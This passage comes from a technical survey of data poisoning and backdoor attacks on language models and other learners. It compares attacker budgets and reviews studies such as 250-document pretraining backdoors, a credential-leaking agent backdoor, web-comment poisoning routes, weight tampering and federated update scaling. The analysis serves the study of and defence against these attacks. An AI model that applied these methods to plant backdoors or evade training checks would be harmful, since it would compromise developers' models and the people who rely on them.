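Sometimes ordinary users type the trigger themselves, as they might with Hu and colleagues' file path or the word "Briefly" in the length attack. The attacker then needs no access after training, but can't control when the backdoor fires or against whom. Such attacks are an exception to NIST's rule that backdoors require control of both training data and test inputs.

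The success rate in use is the share of inputs that contain the trigger multiplied by the ASR. If one request in 1,000 contains the file path, an ASR of 50.9% per attempt gives about five successes in 10,000 requests. For a trigger the attacker has to plant, that share depends on how many inputs the attacker can reach, which the training experiment doesn't measure.

### Two existing ways to describe an attacker

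NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive models such as classifiers:

- Training data control means inserting or modifying training examples.
- Model control means changing the model's parameters, or sending malicious updates when many parties train a model together.
- Testing data control means altering inputs to the finished model, for example by adding a trigger.
- Label limit records whether the attacker can set the labels of the poisoned examples.
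- Source code control covers changes to the training program or the libraries it uses.
- Query access means sending inputs to the model and seeing its answers.

NIST also distinguishes attacks during training from attacks after deployment, and sorts attackers into white-box (full knowledge of the system), black-box (little or none) and gray-box (anything in between).

The list separates kinds of attack well, but it doesn't record how much of the data an attacker controls. Training data control covers "a subset of the training data", so the annotator with a tenth of the dataset and the annotator with half of it get the same entry. An attacker who can add apps to a dataset also gets the same entry as one who can only tweet about vulnerabilities already in it. Deletion and reordering have no separate entries. The closest fit for reordering is source code control, since NIST's examples include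 tampering with the random number generator, which training programs use to shuffle data.

Suciu and colleagues' FAIL model describes the attacker's knowledge in finer detail. Its name stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The first three cover how much the attacker knows about the attacked model's features, learning algorithm and training examples. Leverage is the set of features the attacker can modify.

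One experiment by Suciu and colleagues shows how much an attacker's leverage over the features can matter. The victim model predicts whether an organisation will suffer a data breach, partly from how often its computers appear on public blacklists. They simulated one attacker who had compromised a single blacklist and could affect many organisations through it, and another who had broken into a few organisations and could change their standing on every blacklist. The first, with limited leverage, succeeded in 5% of cases and the second in 63%. Their summary table gives the average, 34%, which describes neither attacker well.

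But leverage describes which features of an item the attacker can change, not how many items. An attacker who can change only the label has the same leverage with access to 10% of the dataset as with 50%. FAIL treats the maximum number of poisoned items as a separate constraint that varies by attack, and it does not record the training stage.

| Condition | NIST's taxonomy | FAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Which items the attacker can reach | An unspecified subset | Not recorded |
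| Which changes are possible | Insertion or modification, and whether the attacker sets labels | Which features the attacker can modify |
| Stage | Training or deployment | Not recorded |
| Knowledge | White, gray or black box | Features, algorithm and training examples |
| Amount | Not recorded | A separate constraint |

Combining the two still wouldn't record *k*. The threat model in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* is more complete than most but also omits *k*. Its attacker knows the clean training data, the model's design and the training procedure, replaces 1% of the training images with slightly altered versions, keeps their labels, and can't change the test image. The threat model doesn't specify which images the attacker may replace. If the attacker can choose any 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then *k* is 100% and *b* is 1%, which is the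 best possible position for an attacker with that budget.

Recording access separately also helps check the results. Wider access can't weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker can always leave the extra items or features alone. Yet in Suciu and colleagues' attack on an image classifier, success rose from 70% to 78% when they limited the attacker to 75% of each image. They suggest that smaller changes made the poison less conspicuous. If so, the unrestricted attacker used its access poorly and could have succeeded more than 70% of the time. There were only 100 targets, so the rise could also be due to chance.

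### What can outsiders write on the web?

Most of these experiments assume the attacker has a certain level of access and don't test whether anyone could get it. Researchers have begun to measure what access is possible for language models trained on web text. According to Graf and colleagues, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), demonstrated two routes. Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the content, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and control what later users of the dataset download from it. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset, so Graf and colleagues asked how much of the rest an outsider could add text to through comment sections.

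They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training datasets, and looked for comment sections. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in their own copies of the pages with short questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the steps used to build Dolma 3. Applied to a million crawled pages, their rates give:

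| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the check for English | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

That is about 0.13% of crawled pages. It measures access, and an attacker could use all of it only by commenting on every page that has comments. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067%, but Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished dataset, while the 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering. If the filters remove other pages at the same rate as pages with comments, outsiders could write on about 2.4% of the finished dataset.

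Graf and colleagues assume the attacker needs to place 250 documents, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient to plant a backdoor during pretraining. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place that many. At 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, but nearly all of them would have nowhere to comment. An attacker who goes only to pages with comments would need about 6,300 successful posts.

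Posting may be harder than this suggests. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% accepted them without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, access falls from 0.13% to about 0.03% of crawled pages. Graf and colleagues tested automated posting on their own copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. All three methods worked, but real sites may have spam filters and moderators. The filtering rates come from a single pipeline, and other developers' filters may let through more or less.

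An attacker who can put text on a web page may not be able to get it into the training data. Anyone can buy advertisements that appear on thousands of sites, yet Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. The archive stores pages before the advertisements load. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the text it could read came from advertisers.

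What the attacker writes also affects how much of it reaches training. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but a backdoor trigger, a meaningless string of four letters, survived in only 6.7%. The 250-document figure is for backdoors, so an attacker using such a trigger would need about fifteen times as many documents for 250 to still contain it after rewriting.

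## In what units should the attack budget be counted?

Graf and colleagues give a poison count in their estimate, 250 documents, while most studies give a poison rate. The difference matters because developers keep enlarging their training sets. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, the attacker must plant more poisoned documents as clean data is added. If it needs a fixed number of documents, extra clean data offers no protection, and collecting it gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned ones.

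### Converting two budgets

Sun and colleagues describe the budget in PoisonForge as 1%, because each training set has 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. The poisoned examples are longer than the clean ones, so they contain about 3,000 of the 171,000 training tokens, or 1.8%. Training passes over the data six times, which gives 60 exposures. (An exposure is one occasion on which training processes a poisoned item.)

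Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors with 250 documents that averaged 1,680 tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

Their smallest model had 600 million parameters and normally trained on about 12 billion tokens. Their largest had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion. The same documents therefore give two very different rates:

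420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

| Unit | PoisonForge | 250 documents, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned items | 10 | 250 |
| Poisoned tokens | 3,000 | 420,000 |
| Share of training tokens | 1.8% | 0.00016% |
| Passes through the data | 6 | 1 |
| Exposures | 60 | 250 |

PoisonForge's attacker has a budget about 11,000 times as large as the other attacker's when measured as a share of tokens. The same budget is 140 times smaller when measured by number of tokens, and about four times smaller when measured by exposures.

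A rate is useful to someone who checks training data by reading a random sample. If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13B model's training set has about 260 million of them, and a reviewer who reads 10,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. The reviewer couldn't calculate that chance from the count alone. But an attacker can't work out how much to write from a rate without knowing the size of the dataset, and a rate per item can differ from a rate per token by a factor of two or more.

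Token counts account for item length, but they depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Souly and colleagues made each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens from one tokenizer's vocabulary. That comes to roughly 800 tokens on average. They report 1,680, probably because the models' own tokenizer splits random strings into smaller pieces.

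Training may also cover only some of the tokens. Sun and colleagues normally trained only on the responses. When they trained three models on the instructions as well, using the same poisoned examples and number of passes, the mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from 38.6% to 17.7%.

Counting exposures captures repetition, which a count of items leaves out. Each pretraining run by Graf and colleagues used only 40 different poisoned texts, repeated until they made up the chosen share of the training tokens. For the largest model at the highest rate, that share was about 52 million tokens. If each text is about 50 tokens long, the model had about a million exposures, or roughly 26,000 per text. Reporting only the 40 texts would make this attack look tiny, but reporting only the million exposures would suggest more variety than the data contained.

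### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using a fixed amount of computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as many tokens, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents scattered at random through the data, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models.

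The attacker wants the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could test it straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, for example, can't be tested until the model has learned to refuse them.

They measured success with perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is:

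perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability a language model gives to each token in the text. A perplexity of 50 means the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each poisoned model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because text was noticeably degraded above that level.

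The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The exact threshold therefore makes little difference to the result with 250 documents. But an average rise of 200 doesn't show how many of the 300 passages ended in gibberish. If each gibberish continuation raised perplexity by 2,000 and the others didn't change, gibberish in one passage out of ten would produce that average. This makes the result hard to compare with an ASR, which counts successes.

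The pass-or-fail results also don't rule out that larger models need somewhat more poisoned documents. Nobody tested a number between 100 and 250, so the smallest model could have needed 110 documents and the largest 240, but that is only about a twofold increase. If the attack had required a constant rate, and 250 documents had been just enough for the 600M model, the 13B model would have needed about 5,400. The training curves suggest the true difference is small. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models, after they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

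In the main comparison, larger models also trained on more data. A larger model may learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution by the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual data help separate these effects for the two smaller models, where a fourfold difference in clean data changed little. These runs don't test the larger models in the same way.

### Near-trigger accuracy and crowded batches

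A second set of experiments used a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. To save computing power, Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with published intermediate versions, and resumed its pretraining from halfway with poisoned data. They reported three rates:

- ASR is the share of outputs that switch language when the trigger is present.
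- Clean accuracy is the share that don't switch when there is no trigger.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share that don't switch when the input contains a similar but different trigger.

Clean accuracy here means one minus the rate of false firing, so a model that wrote terrible English could still score 100%. Ordinary task performance therefore needs a separate test. Souly and colleagues tested one poisoned Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, and its scores were all within about a point of the clean model's.

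Near-trigger accuracy, which measures the backdoor's precision, can change after the poisoning ends. In one experiment, several batches of entirely poisoned text lowered near-trigger accuracy but left clean accuracy unchanged. When training continued on clean data, near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly, while ASR fell slowly. A test immediately after the poisoning would have shown a less precise backdoor than a later test.

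Souly and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and found that models with similar numbers of exposures to poisoned examples had similar ASRs. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, the group of examples that training processes together before each update to the model. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences, so poisoning a tenth of each batch exposes the model to about 1,000 poisoned sequences in ten updates, while poisoning half does so in two. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack requires a certain number of successive updates containing poison, so extra examples in the same update add less.

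This explanation would also account for the larger numbers in the experiment with fully poisoned batches. There, the model reached a high ASR after four batches, or about 4,100 poisoned sequences, so the attack looks much smaller when measured in updates that contain poison than in sequences. The two counts would be nearly the same for an attacker who scatters a few hundred documents through a huge dataset, because two poisoned documents would rarely fall in the same batch.

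### Fine-tuning and the learning rate

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the ASR, even when the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a language-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo, ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

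PoisonForge's models were trained on 10 poisoned examples six times each, which makes 60 exposures. GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on 50 to 90 poisoned examples only once each, so its exposures equal its examples. Counting exposures instead of examples therefore removes most of the difference between the two budgets. The attacks teach different behaviours, so this doesn't show that repeating an example works as well as adding a new one.

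Souly and colleagues also searched for a formula that links ASR to the poison count *β* and the dataset size *n*. For GPT-3.5-turbo they found

ASR = (2 ÷ *n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Solving the fitted formula for *β* at an ASR of 80%, the required number of poisoned examples rises by about 17% when the dataset grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to the paper, many other formulas would fit equally well, so this one describes the tested range and is of little use for predicting results on datasets a million times larger.

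The training settings mattered much more than the amount of data. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of each update) sixteenfold with 1,000 training examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% ASR fell from 90 to 20. In another test, poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning had little effect if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. Each exposure to a poisoned example therefore helps the attacker less when the learning rate is low. A claim such as "50 examples are enough" is specific to a training recipe, even if it holds for datasets of very different sizes.

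The benchmark results for Llama again depend on the choice of control model. On ARC-Easy, a science test, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, scored 75%. The original model scored 95%, but one fine-tuned without poison scored only 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop from the original model's score to the answer format, since the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions.

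### How far does the constant count reach?

Two later fine-tuning studies support the basic result with different behaviours. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The poisoned examples train the model to answer "Sure" when a trigger accompanies a harmful request. Above the threshold, the Llama models were on average five times as likely to produce harmful content with the trigger as without it. With the same number of poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo answered "Sure" nearly every time but then stopped, so its harmful-output ASR was close to zero.

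In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour. Their agent carries out software tasks by writing commands, and the backdoor adds a command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker once the system date reaches a certain year. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, but success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

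The threshold was therefore many times higher than in the language-switching test, but it followed the count more closely than the rate. It also wasn't sharp. In one group of four runs that differed only in random seed, ASR ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so estimating the threshold from one run per count could easily give the wrong value.

For pretraining, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that writing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model in the 250-document experiments was far smaller than leading models. Souly and colleagues express a similar reservation about complex behaviours and note that they did not test the backdoors after realistic post-training. They did simulate post-training on the language-switching models by teaching them to answer German questions in English, and Pythia's attack success rate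 fell to nearly zero. That training directly opposed the attacker's behaviour, so ordinary post-training might remove less of the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues tested command-writing agents after real post-training. With 250 poisoned documents, five runs across three model sizes and two triggers produced no successes, even with 32 attempts at each request. With 2,500 documents, the highest share of requests with at least one success in 32 attempts was 1.4%. Using ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues did therefore appears, at first, to have had almost no effect.

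Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, though, at about 200 tokens each. All 2,500 came to 500,000 tokens (0.0005% of 100 billion), only about a fifth more than the 420,000 used for the gibberish backdoor. Their 250-document runs used roughly an eighth as many poisoned tokens as that backdoor.

| Attack | Documents | Tokens per document | Total poisoned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, Souly and colleagues | 250 | 1,680 | 420,000 |
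| Command, Hu and colleagues | 250 | about 200 | 50,000 |
| Command, Hu and colleagues | 2,500 | about 200 | 500,000 |

The agent backdoor was still far weaker at a similar token budget. It also required an exact command, which the models had to retain through several stages of further training. These differences could explain why it needed more poison. They don't contradict a constant count, because the number of documents an attack needs can stay the same as the dataset grows, whether that number is 250 or 250,000. Hu and colleagues' runs don't show whether their attack has such a constant, because their single-seed results with 50,000 documents ranged from 0.6% to 20.8%, with no steady trend across model sizes.

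The strongest contrary evidence comes from research on memorisation. *Hubble* (2025) inserted the same passages into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each. The model with more clean data memorised the passages less, so dilution mattered at a fixed model size. One possible reason is that ordinary text interferes with the memory of an ordinary passage, while clean data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to correct what the model has learned about it. If so, a constant count would be a better assumption for rare triggers than for triggerless attacks or triggers made of common words. Neither study tested this directly.

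### Where the rate still matters

In *SilentCall*, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the behaviour, but the ratio of poisoned to benign examples largely determined whether it learned to wait for the trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor sent out credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 had a rate that low.

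The benign examples in that study were especially useful for teaching the model when not to act, because each poisoned conversation had been made from a benign one by changing the date and adding the malicious command. Souly and colleagues' Llama experiments similarly included one refused harmful request without the trigger for each poisoned example, and enlarged the dataset with unrelated harmless instructions. Their hundredfold increase in data therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer added many more refusals while the poison count stayed fixed.

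For attacks on ordinary performance, the rate is a natural unit because the clean and corrupted data are teaching the same task. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

*Δ* = perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model − 1

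In their runs, *Δ* was approximately *Cε*^*a*, where *C* and *a* were fitted to the data. Both increased with model size and changed during training.

Halder and colleagues explain why the exponent is surprising. In a smooth problem, a small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to *ε*. The clean model is already at a minimum of the loss, so a small move barely raises the loss, and the damage grows with the square of the distance. The exponent should then be 2, and a tenth as much poison should do a hundredth of the damage. But the fitted exponents were not whole numbers. They show that a less smooth problem could produce such exponents, for example when a few rare examples carry much of the information in the data. It is uncertain how well this describes real language models, because the link relies on an assumption about training that they support only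 with numerical evidence.

### Fewer items, larger changes

An attacker who can alter only a few items may be able to compensate by changing each one more. In PoisonForge, the average ASR for fixed-word poison rose from 26.0% to 57.7% when each poisoned response mentioned the word five times instead of once. The attacker used 10 poisoned examples in both cases, so neither the count nor the item rate reflects the difference.

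Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate this trade-off for a very small model, a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength *α* to a fraction *π* of one class and changes the labels. They define the budget curve as the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen ASR at each poison fraction. For small fractions:

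linear classifier: *α* ∝ *π*^(−1/2)

neuron that learns to detect the trigger: *α* ∝ *π*^(−1/4)

If the poison fraction falls by a factor of 100, the linear classifier needs a trigger 10 times as strong, but the second model needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. The second model responds to the square of the trigger signal, so its response grows faster than the trigger strength. Clean accuracy barely changes in either case. Experiments with small image networks showed an effect in the same direction, and networks that learned their own features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction than networks with frozen features.

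Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the constant-count result, but it explains only part of that result. Under their formula, dilution is slower but still happens, so an attacker who keeps the number of poisoned items fixed while the dataset grows a hundredfold still needs a stronger trigger. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and found almost no dilution.

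### Does a larger model need less poison?

Most of the fine-tuning evidence suggests that larger models are easier to poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion one. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which studied models that write code for chip design, found that average ASR rose with model size. PoisonForge found no significant relationship, but it compared models from five families, so differences between families could hide an effect of size.

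| Study | Models and training | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6B–13B, pretraining | Similar poison count, despite more clean data |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B–4B, pretraining and post-training | Any-of-32 rate rises from 13.1% to 92.7% |
| Graf and colleagues | 65M–1.3B, pretraining and fine-tuning | Larger or similar effect before fine-tuning, smaller after |
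| *Token-Level Generalization* | 1.5B and 7B, fine-tuning | Fewer poisoned examples needed |
| *Semantic Consensus Decoding* | 0.5B–14B, fine-tuning | Average ASR rises from 78.6% to 94.2% |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | 1B and 8B, fine-tuning | Similar threshold, about 50 examples |
| Sun and colleagues | 2B–32B, fine-tuning | No significant relationship |

Hu and colleagues' main experiment tests the effect of model size more clearly than most of the pretraining work, because all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison rate, and therefore the same poison count. Attack success rose with model size for both the file-path trigger, shown in the table, and the rare-string trigger.

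In the study by Graf and colleagues, larger models trained on more tokens, so a fixed rate gave them more poison. At a rate of 0.001%, the poisoned text shifted the 65M model's preference towards the attacker's company by 3.0 percentage points, and the 709M model's by 11.1 points. That looks like a strong effect of model size, but the larger model had also seen about 11 times as many poisoned tokens. A comparison at similar token counts gives a different picture:

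| Model | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |

The two models shifted by similar amounts after training on about the same number of poisoned tokens, although their poison rates differed by a factor of ten. This is consistent with an attack needing a constant number of poisoned tokens, not a constant rate. The attack targeted beliefs and had no trigger, unlike a backdoor, and the test used only 60 comparisons per model.

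Graf and colleagues found that, at a poison rate of 0.1%, the 65M model kept about 40% of its shift after fine-tuning, while the 1.3B model kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with larger models keeping much stronger backdoors after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may change a general preference more than a response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning conversations. But the studies also differ in their training data and range of model sizes, so the claim that larger models are more vulnerable is better supported for backdoors than for poisoning in general.

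### Money and effort

An attacker may be limited mainly by the cost of getting poison into the data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, for around $60. That is about 40,000 items at 0.15 cents each. Such a price helps show who could afford an attack, but it applies to one way of gaining access at one time. It doesn't include the work of designing the poison, and it would change if dataset builders started checking that the files they download match the originals.

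The attacker's effort depends heavily on whether the attack requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the dataset. Under Graf and colleagues' assumptions, 250 poisoned documents require about 6,300 successful comments on web pages. If the dataset grows tenfold, the attacker still needs about 6,300 comments if the required number stays at 250, but about 63,000 if the required share stays the same.

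## What changes when the attacker writes parameters, client updates or stored documents?

Some attackers never touch the training set. A dishonest cloud provider can alter a model's parameters directly. Someone who controls a few phones can send malicious updates to a model that many phones train together. And anyone who can edit a page that a chatbot looks up may change its answers while the model stays the same. An evaluator still has to measure ordinary task performance and the targeted outcome separately, but poisoned training examples are no longer the right unit for the attack budget, and each case needs its own control:

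| The attacker writes | Attack budget | Ordinary performance | Targeted outcome | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Weights or bits changed, and relative size of the change | Clean accuracy or utility | ASR | The same model before the change |
| Client updates | Share of malicious clients, rounds attended, update size | Main-task accuracy, round by round | Backdoor accuracy, round by round | A training run with honest clients only |
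| Stored documents or agent memory | Number of texts, and when the attacker inserts them | Untargeted questions answered, tasks completed | How often the system retrieves the poison, and how often it acts on it | The same system with a clean store |

### Counting changed weights

Wu (2026), in *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs*, defines the budgets for poisoned data and changed parameters side by side. In simplified form, with *D* for the clean training data and *θ* for the original parameters:

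poisoned data: new parameters = result of training on *D* and Δ*D*, with size of Δ*D* ≤ *ε*

changed parameters: new parameters = *θ* + Δ*θ*, with number of changed weights ≤ *k* or size of Δ*θ* ≤ *δ*

The size of Δ*D* can be the number of poisoned examples or the largest change to any feature of an example. For parameters, *k* limits how many weights the attacker changes and *δ* limits how far they move in total. Studies often express that distance as a relative size:

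relative size = √(sum of squared changes) ÷ √(sum of squared original weights)

A study should report both the number of weights the attacker changes and the relative size of the change, because different attacks can have the same relative size. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, each with a magnitude of 0.02. Changing every weight by 0.1% gives a relative size of 0.1%. So does changing a single weight by 1.8, which is about 90 times its original value.

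Some attackers flip individual bits in the computer's memory, and measuring their budget by the number of bits flipped has the same weakness. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a one-bit budget lets an attacker change 0.5 to about 0.504 by flipping the last bit, or to roughly 1.7 × 10^38 by flipping the highest bit of the exponent.

Measuring ordinary performance is simpler when the attacker changes a model's parameters directly than when they poison its training data. The original model is the right control because only the attacker's change separates the two models, with no randomness from training. For example, when Gu and colleagues multiplied some of their traffic-sign detector's weights, the multiplication caused the whole drop in clean accuracy.

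### Why poisoned examples don't convert into changed weights

A poisoned example changes the weights only through training. In the simplest kind of training, one step changes them by

Δ*θ* = −*α* × *G*

where *α* is the learning rate and *G* is the sum of the gradients of the examples in the batch. An example's gradient gives, for each weight, how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on the example. A single poisoned example can therefore change billions of weights slightly. Adding a second one may not increase the number of changed weights at all, since it mostly moves the same weights further.

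How far the parameters move depends on the learning rate, the number of passes, the other examples and any later training. Souly and colleagues, for example, needed far fewer poisoned examples at a higher learning rate. With LoRA, the same ten examples change far fewer parameters than they would if the developer trained the whole model.

A researcher could train one model with the poison and one without it, then measure the distance between their weights. But that distance would apply only to one training recipe, and part of it could come from randomness in training. It also would not be the smallest change that produces the same behaviour, because an attacker who can edit the weights directly can make changes that training would be unlikely to make.

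### How large a change does a backdoor need?

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, measured the relative size of such changes while designing AFTUNE, a system for checking the work of cloud providers. A customer pays a provider to fine-tune a model but can't see its weights. The provider records intermediate results during training, and secure hardware later recomputes the parts the customer chooses to check. Different chips round numbers differently, so the check must allow small discrepancies, and a dishonest provider might try to hide an attack among them.

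To test this, Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest weight changes that would either plant a backdoor without disturbing clean behaviour or make the model give a wrong answer on a chosen input. They used two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and two image models. The successful changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences, so a provider couldn't hide them among those differences.

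They describe the measured sizes as a lower bound, because each attack had to work on only one sample and a useful backdoor would have to work on many. That is reasonable, but finding a change that works doesn't rule out a smaller one that the search missed. The gap is wide enough that a moderate overestimate wouldn't alter the conclusion about rounding. The experiment also allowed every weight to change, so it gives no estimate of how few weights an attacker would need to change.

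AFTUNE's own unit is the block, which covers a few layers of the model over a few training steps. If the attacker tampers with *k* blocks and the customer checks a random share *π* of them, then

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − *π*)^*k*

A customer who checks 1% of 1,000 blocks has about a 65% chance of catching an attack that touches 100 blocks, but only a 2% chance if it touches two. Concentrating the changes in fewer blocks therefore helps the attacker, even if it makes each change larger. Jin and colleagues tested two published backdoor methods that each changed four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which fell within two blocks. Both methods caused large deviations, but a customer would have noticed them only by checking at least one of those two blocks.

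### Malicious clients in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. They train it on their own data and send back the changes, which the server averages. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the rule as

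new model = old model + (*η* ÷ *n*) × sum of the updates received

where *n* is the number of clients and *η* is a setting on the server. With 100 clients and *η* = 1, each update counts for a hundredth of its size. An attacker who trains on poisoned data and submits the result has little effect, because the honest updates outweigh it. But if the attacker multiplies the update by *n* ÷ *η*, here 100, the new model will be close to the attacker's own. The size of the update is therefore part of the budget, along with the number of malicious clients.

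They tested this on two tasks. In the first, 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with 10 chosen at random for each round. The attacker wanted the classifier to label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. In the second, 83,293 Reddit users trained a model to predict the next word, with 100 users taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to predict a particular word after a particular phrase.

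When the server picked a single attacker in a single round, backdoor accuracy (the ASR on backdoor inputs) immediately rose to nearly 100% and then gradually fell. Even a fairly weak backdoor in the word predictor lasted more than 20 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that the attack did not affect main-task accuracy, their term for ordinary performance. Poisoning the data without multiplying the client's update had no such effect on backdoor accuracy.

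They also varied the share of clients under the attacker's control:

| Task | Share needed with enlarged updates | Share needed with poisoned data only | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 1% | 20% | High, and the same for both |
| Word prediction | 0.01% | 2.5% | About 50% |

According to the paper's introduction, a word-prediction attack needs 8 malicious clients out of 80,000 (0.01%) if they enlarge their updates and 400 (0.5%) if they don't, a 50-fold difference. In the paper's results, the difference is 250-fold.

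Backdoor accuracy for the cars is also measured from very few photographs. For each backdoor, the researchers kept three images out of the attacker's training data and tested the model on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. The result shows whether the model recognises those three cars from different angles and distances, but is weak evidence about other green cars. In a separate test with a pixel pattern as the trigger, data poisoning failed and backdoor accuracy stayed at 10%, the share of the images that really were birds.

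### Which round should the evaluator test?

The share of malicious clients doesn't determine how often they take part. One attacker among the 100 image clients can expect to take part in 10 of 100 rounds. Eight attackers among the 83,293 Reddit users can expect to be picked once in total over 100 rounds, and there is a 38% chance that the server never picks any of them. Studies should therefore report how many rounds the attackers took part in, as well as their share.

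Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy is high for even one round, since people may use the model while training continues. This suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but the number of rounds the backdoor survives is a more useful measure when the attacker wants lasting control. In their image classifier, backdoor accuracy fell after the attack and later rose again, so a single test could have missed the backdoor.

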